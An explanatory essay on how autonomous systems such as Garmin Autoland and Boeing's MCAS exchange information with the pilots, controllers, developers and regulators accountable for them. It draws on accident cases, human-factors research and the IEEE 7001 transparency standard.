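# Communication between autonomous systems and the people accountable for them in safety-critical work

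## Who decides, who is accountable and what they need to exchange

Autonomous systems, such as those that drive taxis or land aircraft, are machines and programs that act for long stretches without a person directing each step. People remain accountable for what these systems do. In safety-critical work, where an error can injure or kill, those people and the system need to exchange information. An operator supervises or assists the system while it runs, a developer designs and maintains it, and a regulator decides whether anyone may use it.

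### A landing near Denver

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a small twin-engine aircraft, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that can fly and land an aircraft by itself, then engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there, landed and braked to a stop. No person approved the choice of airport, which Garmin's software makes from factors such as runway dimensions, wind and rain.

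The software also spoke on the radio. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the synthetic voice, which gave the aircraft's position, the words "pilot incapacitation" and a landing time 19 minutes away. Both pilots were conscious. According to the company that managed the aircraft, they chose to leave Autoland engaged because of cloud, mountains, icing and a pressure failure they could not explain. Controllers at the airport had little way of knowing this. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, reports that no other voice from the aircraft came through on the tower's frequency. The controllers cleared the airspace, and about a minute before touchdown one of them said "if you can hear me" in a message to the crew.

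The pilots were accountable for the flight because US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Garmin is accountable for the design, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for certifying it. The certification relied on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation news site The Air Current found that this safety case assumed a crew unable to fly. An aircraft with no working pilot will probably crash, so Garmin could argue for a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems must meet. The pilots on this flight were conscious, so their reliance on the system fell outside the safety case's assumption. Garmin began to revisit its assumptions, and the FAA opened an investigation.

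One flight provides little evidence about how Autoland works with an alert crew, and little more is available. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

### What the people involved have to know

Autoland is a software agent, which is a program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The aircraft keeps flying its course unless a person stops it. Much of the software in dangerous workplaces is not an agent in this sense. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments. DAISY applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and reported symptoms, then suggests diagnoses and tests. A clinician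 makes the final judgement, so nothing happens to the patient until a person acts.

A communication gap occurs when the software or the accountable person does not get needed information in time and in a usable form. The gap can arise in the machine, in the message or in the person reading it. The controllers near Denver faced one because the only report they had about the crew's condition was false. The pilots may have faced another. Autoland cannot "go around", or break off a bad approach and climb away for a second attempt, and the flight manual supplement that describes Autoland to King Air pilots does not mention this, according to The Air Current.

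A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. A pilot who never learns that the system cannot perform a go-around has a faulty mental model. If a truck is on the runway, that pilot might wait for the system to climb.

Situation awareness concerns the present moment more than the machine's general habits. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the idea its standard form in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a guide from the engineers' professional body, sets out the three levels of the model:

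- **Perception** is noticing what is present. A pilot sees the cabin altitude reading climb.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what it means. The pilot realises that the cabin is losing air and that anyone without a mask will soon pass out.
- **Projection** is anticipating what will happen next. The pilot expects Autoland to descend and turn towards an airport.

Each level depends on the one below, so a pilot who misses the reading will get the rest wrong too. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley treated attention and working memory as the main limits on what an operator can take in, and mental models as a way round them. Someone who already knows how a system behaves does not have to work it out from the instruments during an emergency. Relying on a mental model is dangerous when the model is wrong, because the pilot can read every instrument correctly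 and still predict the wrong manoeuvre.

### How much the human still does

Some systems need a person to watch them constantly, some call on a person only when they need one, and some run with nobody on board. The most widely used vocabulary for these arrangements is for road vehicles and comes from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Disputes about communication mostly concern the levels in between.

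At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout and takes over immediately when necessary. At Levels 3 and 4 the system does all the driving under specified conditions. At Level 3 a person must still respond "in a timely manner" to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume control. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to stand ready and the vehicle can travel empty.

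The levels also determine who brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue. At Level 3, the human decides whether to do this. A Level 4 vehicle must do it without human help, although the place where it stops is not always the safest one available.

Each arrangement requires a different exchange of information. A Level 2 system does not recognise every hazard and cannot warn of those it misses, so the driver has to watch the road directly. The Level 3 user may look away, but SAE International still expects that person to notice an obvious mechanical fault, such as broken suspension, which may not trigger a request to intervene. A person who assists a Level 4 vehicle remotely sees and feels only what the vehicle transmits.

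These roles describe what the designers expect. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver in SAE's sense, and SAE notes that its roles are technical, not legal. The level number therefore doesn't establish who will be accountable for a crash or whether that person had the means to prevent it. In the King Air, the technical and legal roles differed because Garmin built Autoland to work without help from anyone in the cockpit, much like a Level 4 car, while the law kept the pilots in charge.

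### The loop and its clocks

Information travels in a loop between the system and a person. The system senses its surroundings, decides, acts and reports. The person reads the report, judges it and replies, for example with a command or by deliberately leaving the system alone. The reply changes what the system does next.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) analyses this two-way exchange for agents built on language models, which do tasks such as booking flights and editing code. It identifies five difficulties in getting information from the agent to the user, three in getting it from the user to the agent, and four that affect both directions. It describes the goal as common ground, meaning a working agreement about what the person wants and how the agent will pursue it. To establish that agreement, the person has to state an instruction and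 also be able to check that the agent took it as intended, preferably before the agent does something irreversible. The paper's examples come from offices and online shops, where a mistake usually costs money, but the need to check is greater when the agent is flying an aircraft.

By this measure, communication on the King Air was lopsided. Autoland reported its position, chosen runway and arrival time, but the crew could send back almost nothing. The managing company called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)" because the pilots could only let it fly or cancel it. A nearby pilot recorded one of the crew saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice replying that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland. Garmin had designed a touchscreen that let passengers talk to controllers without touching the flight controls, but The Air Current reported that the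 company had given less thought to what a conscious pilot might want.

A slower part of the loop starts after the event, when recordings and reports go to the developer, who may change the design, and to the regulator, who may change the rules or withdraw permission.

The time available varies widely between parts of the loop. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second, so a warning may be useful to a Level 2 driver for less than a second. That is long enough for a tone or a jolt through the wheel, but not for a sentence. The controllers near Denver had 19 minutes, which was enough time to hold other traffic and position rescue vehicles, and a correction would still have been useful had one reached them.

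Regulators work over days and months. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires named companies to report the most serious crashes involving automated driving within five days of learning of them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets a later deadline for less serious crashes, the fifteenth of the following month, so a company that learns of a minor collision on June 1 has until July 15. Accident investigations take longer. After a commuter aircraft crashed near Nome, Alaska, in February 2025, the NTSB took almost eighteen months to publish its findings in *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management* (2026). That crash was not an automation case, but it gives an idea of the pace. Findings that arrive this late can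 only protect later flights, and they depend on someone having kept the records.

### Transparency, explanation and accountability

Transparency, explanation and accountability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency means that information about the system is available. An explanation gives a reason for a decision. Accountability means that someone must answer for the result. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes explainability as resting on transparency, and accountability as the ultimate aim of both. This is a reasonable list of things to build, but building one does not produce the next.

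*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines transparency as a relation between a system and a person. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that the questions they legitimately need to ask can be answered from its structure. A Garmin engineer can tell from the design whether Autoland will go around if the runway is blocked, but a pilot who has only the manual supplement cannot, so the same software is transparent to the engineer but not to the pilot. Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the person can understand the answer, which is a large part of the difficulty in a cockpit with a pressure failure.

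An explanation can be clear and wrong. The reason given, "pilot incapacitation", was easy to understand and the controllers acted on it sensibly, but it described the emergency Garmin had designed for instead of the one that was happening. Even an accurate explanation may not show who is responsible. Many techniques for explaining a machine-learning model after the fact identify the inputs that most influenced its output, and *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that such a list contains no "explicit locus of responsibility". An engineer might learn that glare on a camera influenced a braking decision and still not know who should have ruled out driving in glare.

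Accountability is harder to define. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. In most definitions, however, one party owes an account of its conduct to another that has the standing to demand it. The process starts with information. A debate follows, in which the second party asks questions and the first defends itself. The process ends in a judgement, which may bring a penalty or a remedy.

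Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with an invented earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late because it met an obstacle missing from its map, and the human operator asks why it didn't request a new survey. The robot answers that its rules allow a request only when the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and orders more frequent mapping, which means postponing the drones' maintenance. Some days later several drones fail because they missed that maintenance, and the operator's supervisor calls the operator to account. In the example, then, a machine can supply an account and take part in the questioning. But the aviation policy consultant Anna Dietrich told The Air Current that accountability itself "can only reside with a human actor" or an organisation made up of humans.

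Cranefield and Oren report that the political scientist Jonathan Fox reviewed the evidence from human institutions and concluded that transparency and accountability do not necessarily generate each other. Opening the records is a start, but full accountability also requires the power to demand answers and to impose a sanction or obtain compensation. *Accountability of Generative AI* (2025) similarly holds that, for AI, transparency can contribute to accountability but is not sufficient for it.

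In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in front of them and pulled it over. They had the facts they needed but, as Newsday reported, no driver to ticket, and there was no rule about who should receive the penalty. Arizona and Texas had changed their laws so that police could cite robotaxis, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, while California chose a "notice of noncompliance", due to begin in July 2026.

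Operators should worry most about the reverse case, in which people are accountable but lack information. The Air Current judged that if the King Air had crashed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it properly. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, a company developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, asks what information and means of control a person must have before anyone can fairly hold that person accountable.

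## Finding where an exchange broke down

To decide whether the people accountable for a system had the information they needed, an investigator has to find where it stopped. A faulty sensor that nothing checks and a warning lost among a dozen others can both leave a pilot uninformed. A second sensor would expose the fault but would not help the pilot notice the warning.

### Seven places to look

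The investigator starts by identifying one piece of information that somebody needed, such as "this airspeed is false", and the last moment it would have been useful. The investigator then traces it from the machine to the display, to the person, back to the machine and out to other organisations. The information can stop at any of seven points along this path.

| Break | Sign that reveals it | Kind of remedy |
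|---|---|---|
| **Silent failure:** the system does not detect its own error and so gives no warning | The system's status looks normal while a second sensor or a witness contradicts it | An independent check, and a limit on what the system may do on the strength of one source |
| **Unreported trouble:** the system holds the relevant data but sends no message | The recorder contains a value or trend that no display brought to anyone's attention | A new report, which should cover unusual effort as well as outright failure |
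| **Unusable message:** the terms do not fit the person's task | People read the message correctly and still ask what is wrong | Wording or graphics built around the decision the person has to make |
| **Late or crowded message** | Too little time remained to act, or many alerts arrived together | Earlier and fewer warnings, or an automatic response if no warning could come early enough |
| **Misreading** | The person's action would have been right in a different situation | A clearer picture of what the system is doing, and training that corrects the mental model |
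| **Failed reply:** the person's answer is wrong, or the system misapplies it | What the person intended differs from what the system did next | Controls with visible effects, confirmation of commands and a way to undo them |
| **Loss between teams** | Somebody elsewhere had the information before the event | A named person with a duty to pass it on, and a form that asks for it |

One accident can involve several of these breaks, so investigators should keep looking after they find the first. Checking for them in order also saves effort. For example, a clearer display could not have shown an error that the system never detected.

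Unusable messages and misreadings look alike in a flight recording or a log. To tell them apart, the investigator can show the same message to several qualified people who were not involved. If most of them misunderstand it, the message needs changing. If most understand it, the more likely causes are the training, workload or expectations of the person who misread it.

### How automation hides trouble

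In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators often fail to notice that an automatic system has gone wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching for rare faults. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

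The operator also has to check a computer that the company installed because it can decide faster and use more data than a person. Nobody can follow its decisions one by one, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. When a fault appears, the operator takes over with skills that have faded from disuse and without a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get that feel.

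Automatic control can hide a fault. A controller that holds a value steady will correct for a growing fault, so the displayed value stays normal until the controller cannot correct any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of degrading gracefully.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), described two flights on which an autopilot masked a fault. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot countered the resulting turn until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. On the other flight, the autopilot turned the control wheel to compensate for a fuel leak, and the crew noticed only after the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading.

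Norman argued that a first officer flying by hand would probably have told the captain that the aircraft needed more and more correction. He concluded that the problem was the missing remark, not automation itself. As support, he cited a crash in which automation played no part. In 1979, the first officer of a commuter aircraft approaching Cape Cod, Massachusetts, told the captain that they were too low and got no answer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly dead, but he rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not alert the first officer.

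On both autopilot flights the evidence was in plain view, because the control wheel had turned. In an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, in which Norman took part, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the incident report. Woods and Sarter (1998) distinguish the availability of data from its observability, which concerns the mental work needed to extract meaning from it, in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. An investigator who establishes that a reading was on the panel has shown only that it was available.

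### Modes, alarms and teamwork

Many autopilots have modes, which are settings that change what an input does. If a pilot enters a descent angle while the autopilot is in a mode that treats the number as a descent rate, the aircraft will descend more steeply or more gently than the pilot intended. This is a mode error, and Woods and Sarter point out that it takes both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets one input in several ways. Mode confusion is the wider problem of misunderstanding what the current mode is or does. It had contributed to four recent airline accidents when NASA published *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*.

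Some systems also change mode without a direct command. The pilots may discover this only when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. Woods and Sarter call such events automation surprises, and studied them through conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions. They found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
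- The user's mental model has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Crews generally noticed the mismatch from the movement of the aircraft and not from the displays, which could leave too little time to recover.

Adding an alarm after each incident, a common response, can make communication worse. An alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early, when it is a nuisance, or too late to help. Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that builds in stages as the automation approaches its limits. They also want designers to test each new signal alongside signals that might compete with it, since one that is clear alone may be useless in an emergency.

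Much of this concerns what the machine tells the person. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, widened the question to what each side owes the other. They started from the way people coordinate and derived ten requirements for a software agent:

1. Enter into a "basic compact", an agreement to work towards shared goals and to announce when it can no longer do its part.
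2. Model what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty.
3. Behave predictably.
4. Accept direction.
5. Make its status and intentions obvious.
6. Interpret its partners' signals.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
8. Plan jointly, treating every plan as open to revision.
9. Help direct attention to what matters.
10. Keep down the time and effort that coordination costs.

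Someone who sends a message also needs evidence that it was received. In one of their examples, a critical event appeared on a large shared display during an army exercise. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had seen the event, so he called that person to check.

The ten requirements are research goals, and the paper does not test whether meeting them prevents accidents. Its writers thought in 2004 that no foreseeable machine could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make. Agents can now hold a conversation, but that does not make them predictable. Bansal and colleagues point out that an agent built on a language model can take different steps each time it runs, partly because its actions change the conditions it works in.

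### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX 8, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, is the fullest account of the first accident.

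Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. The software tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It works only when the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the wing meets the air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training before flying it.

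The left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS used only the left sensor on that flight, so the software could not distinguish a bad reading from a real approach to a stall. No change to the cockpit display would have fixed this. The redesign the FAA approved in November 2020 compares readings from both sensors.

**Unreported trouble.** The flight recorder logged both angle-of-attack (AOA) readings during the take-off run, so the aircraft held the evidence. Boeing's certified design included an "AOA DISAGREE" message on every MAX. But a subcontractor wrote the software, and in the installed version the message worked only on aircraft with an optional AOA indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this during certification. Boeing found the discrepancy after the MAX entered service, judged that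 it did not affect safety and left the correction for the next display software update.

**Unusable message.** The crew saw messages that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The false angle caused these disagreements, but none of the messages identified the sensor or mentioned the movement of the tail. Within seconds of take-off the first officer correctly reported the airspeed message, then asked what was wrong with the aircraft.

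**Late or crowded message.** A stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side at lift-off and continued for most of the flight. Other instruments contradicted it, showing the aircraft fairly level and at high speed. Voice warnings about bank angle and low airspeed followed. After the first officer reported a "flight control problem", the controllers also gave the crew eight heading changes. The controllers' procedures did not treat that phrase as an emergency, and the crew received no priority because they never declared one.

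**Misreading.** The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so the crew did not know that a system could repeatedly lower the nose. They turned to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which fitted the messages on the display. The runaway stabilizer procedure, which uses two switches to cut electrical power to the tail's trim motor, would have stopped MCAS. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that it was diving. Even so, that crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

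Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise the stabilizer's movement from the changing flight path and the turning trim wheel, and would react within three seconds, a figure from FAA guidance. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds. But MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds before he used the electric trim switch to move it back, and the second time he took eight seconds. According to KNKT, he was reacting to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS itself.

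The simulator tests behind these assumptions were milder than the accident. Boeing tested an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, although MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at low speed. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker and other alerts that such a reading would trigger. Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would trim out each movement. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Because of that rating, Boeing did not have to do two detailed failure analyses. According to KNKT, one of them could have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

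**Failed reply.** Pressing the electric trim switch countered the MCAS software but also reset it, so it could act again five seconds later. The flight record shows that MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes while the crew trimmed it back up. The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the trimming. The first officer pressed the switch too briefly to undo each movement. Within a minute he was pulling on the column with about 46 kilograms of force, and the aircraft was diving at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

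The Ethiopian crew had better information, because after the first accident Boeing had issued a bulletin directing pilots to the runaway stabilizer procedure. They used the cut-out switches but could not complete the procedure, because the aircraft was by then flying too fast, with the engines still at take-off thrust, for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

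Information can be lost when one team reports a problem to another. After the flight on the evening before the Lion Air crash, the captain recorded three cockpit alerts in the maintenance log. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cut-out switches, which were back in their normal position when the engineer arrived. The engineer followed the procedure for the reported symptoms, but that procedure did not include a test of the sensor's values. The captain's separate safety report left out the same facts, and the airline's duty manager took the problem for an everyday fault. The safety department did not process the report until the next working day.

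Information also failed to reach the FAA. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification plans independently. During development, Boeing had extended the software to operate at lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about this change. The group, which was responsible for training requirements, left MCAS out of its report, and the US manuals and training materials that drew on the report omitted it too. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

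### Would better feedback have been enough?

Norman's argument explains much of the Lion Air accident. KNKT thought that the previous evening's crew would most likely have written down an AOA DISAGREE message if one had appeared, and that the maintenance procedure for that message would have exposed the faulty sensor. The message might therefore have kept the aircraft on the ground.

The case for feedback is weaker in flight. The accident crew already had more alerts than they could deal with, and another might have helped them or might have added to the overload. The 2020 redesign restored the missing message, but it also limits MCAS to one activation for each high reading and ensures that a pilot can overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing and the FAA had accepted that the software should have less power, however well it reported what it was doing.

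Critics of partial automation hold that designers should not automate some tasks at all while a person has to stand by. They build on Bainbridge's argument that a failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, "the process should not be built". By this reasoning, a standby human does not protect against fast failures, although having one can make a design look safer.

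Norman later moved towards this position. In 1989 he blamed the trouble on automation of intermediate ability and proposed making it either less intelligent or more so. He also admitted that nobody knew how to build feedback that informs people without irritating them. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk about cars, he warned that "the dangers lie in partial automation". The crew of an airliner at cruising height may have several minutes to work out what has happened, while a driver has a second or two. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking away from the road.

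He still asked for better feedback, but now he also wanted drivers to give continual high-level guidance, such as where to turn and how fast to go, to keep their attention from drifting. In the talk he cited a successful team of people and rescue robots, which is encouraging but is little evidence that a motorist would stay alert for hours.

The disagreement is largely about time. A designer can compare the interval between the first detectable sign of trouble and the last point at which action would help with the time a person needs to notice, understand and respond. Better feedback can lengthen that interval when trouble builds slowly, as it did in the China Airlines engine, but not when the failure is sudden.

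People can also need more time than designers expect. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew member, a trained pilot sitting beside the captain, took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Norman's claim therefore holds for many slow failures, but the critics are right about fast ones. For those, the designer has to either make the machine safe without the human or leave the task to a person throughout.

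### When "human error" is a fair diagnosis

Woods and Sarter report that accident analyses find a breakdown in human performance in about 70 to 75 percent of aviation mishaps, but this does not mean better pilots would have prevented them all. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how organisations commonly blame an accident on people at the "sharp end", those in direct contact with the work, whose unreliability supposedly undermined a system that otherwise worked as designed. Investigators who stop there have identified who acted last but not why the action seemed reasonable.

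An inquiry that looked only at the Lion Air first officer's performance would have missed the problem with the software. He was slow to find the airspeed checklist and trimmed too little, and his training records showed difficulty with checklists and aircraft handling. A stronger pilot might have saved the flight, but replacing the first officer would have left other crews with the same software. Three crews are known to have encountered this fault on the MAX in service, and two lost their aircraft. The crew that survived had a third pilot in the cockpit.

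Moving the blame to a designer or a manager is just as incomplete. Woods and Sarter reject that move because it only shifts the end of the inquiry back one step. The engineers who assumed a three-second response were following official guidance, so a useful investigation also covers where the guidance came from and whether anyone had tested it on crews facing several alerts at once.

It is fair to call an action "human error" when the person had the necessary information in a usable form, and the training, time and means to act on it, but did something most competent colleagues would not have done. The comparison with colleagues matters because hindsight makes the right choice look obvious. Records sometimes show how many colleagues made each choice. For example, Boeing knew of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stick shaker had activated during or shortly after take-off. Eighteen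 crews returned to the airport, three diverted to the nearest one, five continued to their destination, and one outcome is unknown.

One of those five was the Lion Air crew on the evening before the accident. They knew that the stick shaker was active and the stabilizer had run away, they had regained control, and they had time to think. KNKT called their decision to continue the flight "highly unusual", and it is reasonable to call it an error of judgement. But that doesn't fully explain the decision, because none of the three checklists they completed told them to land at the nearest suitable airport.

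The captain's log entry is a clearer example. It left out the stick-shaker warning, although the airline's manual listed such warnings among the events that crews had to report and he was safely on the ground when he wrote it. KNKT found that he had regarded the shaking as a result of the airspeed fault and did not understand how the symptoms fitted together, which explains the omission but does not justify it. A practical remedy is a form with fields for what the crew felt and which switches they used, so that the report does not depend on the captain's own diagnosis.

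## Deciding what each person needs to be told

The Lion Air captain's log entry left out facts that the maintenance engineer needed to choose the right tests. Designers can find gaps like this before an accident by starting with what each person has to do and working out what they need to be told to do it.

### From duties to facts

The derivation takes four steps for each person who has a duty connected with the system:

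1. List the decisions that the duty requires.
2. List the facts that could change each decision.
3. Estimate the time between the moment a fact becomes available and the last moment it is useful.
4. Note what the person already knows and which terms they use at work.

A fact that could not change any of a person's decisions only lengthens the message to them, although someone else may need that fact.

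On the King Air, the pilot in command had to decide whether to leave Autoland engaged. Autoland cannot go around, which was relevant to that decision. Nobody should have to learn that during an approach, so it belongs in the manual and in training. The runway is not known until the system chooses it, so it belongs on the cockpit display. The controllers had to decide whether to expect a reply from the crew, and a few words on the radio would have been enough to tell them whether anyone on board was conscious.

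Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, recommend starting with the people concerned, their goals, what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable. An elderly person with a domestic robot needs less detail about how it works than the agency that certifies such robots. Job titles are a poor guide to these needs. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times. For example, the Lion Air captain was an operator while flying and a witness when he wrote the log.

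Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, use similar elements to define an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The representative has the background knowledge typical of the group, so a designer who uses the definition has to name the group before writing anything. Leue and colleagues also distinguish the context of the event from the context of the explanation. In their example, a man tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later gets a notification on his phone. The notification can no longer help him get his coffee, but it might help him decide whether to call a technician.

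Starting from duties overlooks people who bear a risk but have no duty. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify a chest X-ray without a radiologist reviewing the result. According to its analysis, nobody tells the patients that software read the image, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it. Patients have no task in the screening, so a list of duties would include nothing for them, even though a missed infection harms them first. Designers should therefore also list the decisions each person is entitled to make, such as refusing the automated reading or asking for a second one. Brown and Yamoah draw on published deployments and did not survey patients, so they cannot show how many would use such a right.

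### The IEEE 7001 standard

IEEE 7001 is a standard on transparency for autonomous systems of every kind, from vehicles to diagnostic software. The engineers' body approved it in December 2021 and published it the following March. IEEE (2022) explicitly includes safety-critical systems in its scope. The standard defines transparency as a transfer of information, from the system or its designers to a stakeholder, that is truthful, bears on the causes of what the system did and comes in a form meaningful to that person. It distinguishes five groups of stakeholders:

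- **End users** need a simple way to learn what the system is doing and why.
- **The public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the developer tested the system, and at higher levels the source code and test materials.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of events and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.
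- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need the investigators' findings and evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) were helping to write the draft when they described it in *IEEE P7001*, which gives shortened definitions for robots. The table paraphrases those definitions for two groups, except for level 5 for end users, which comes from the later text.

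| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | No transparency | No transparency |
| **1** | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| **2** | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
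| **3** | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in speech or text | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| **4** | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| **5** | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

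Unlike the users' levels, the investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. A designer may give users the simulation without the manual. The reasons added at level 4 matter a great deal to investigators. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that the recorders in some driverless cars showed what went wrong in an accident but not why.

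The clearest difference between the 2021 paper and the final standard is level 5 for end users, which the paper marks "not defined". The standard's wording for the other user levels is broader because it covers all systems. For instance, the manual has become "accessible information" about scenarios and general principles. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) used the August 2021 draft for *Mind The Gap* and found no significant change in the published text that affected their study of the user levels.

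The working group made each level testable by defining it as a property that an assessor can find either present or absent. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that calling a system "compliant" is misleading without its score for every group. The Lion Air aircraft shows why each group needs its own score. Its flight recorder logged both angle-of-attack sensors, much as level 2 requires for investigators, but the pilots' manual, the basis of level 1 for users, left out MCAS.

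Engineers can use the scales to assess a finished product or to specify one that does not exist yet. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both uses with invented robots. In a System Transparency Assessment, they score RoboTED, a talking teddy bear, and list the evidence for each score. The bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual and an online visual guide, and level 2 for investigators because it has a data log. In a System Transparency Specification, engineers decide which levels are needed and then design the product to meet them. The maker of a hospital cleaning robot decides that investigators will need level 3, a log that includes high-level decisions, but rejects levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording why a higher level is unnecessary is perhaps the most useful practice in the standard, because a reviewer can then challenge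 the reason.

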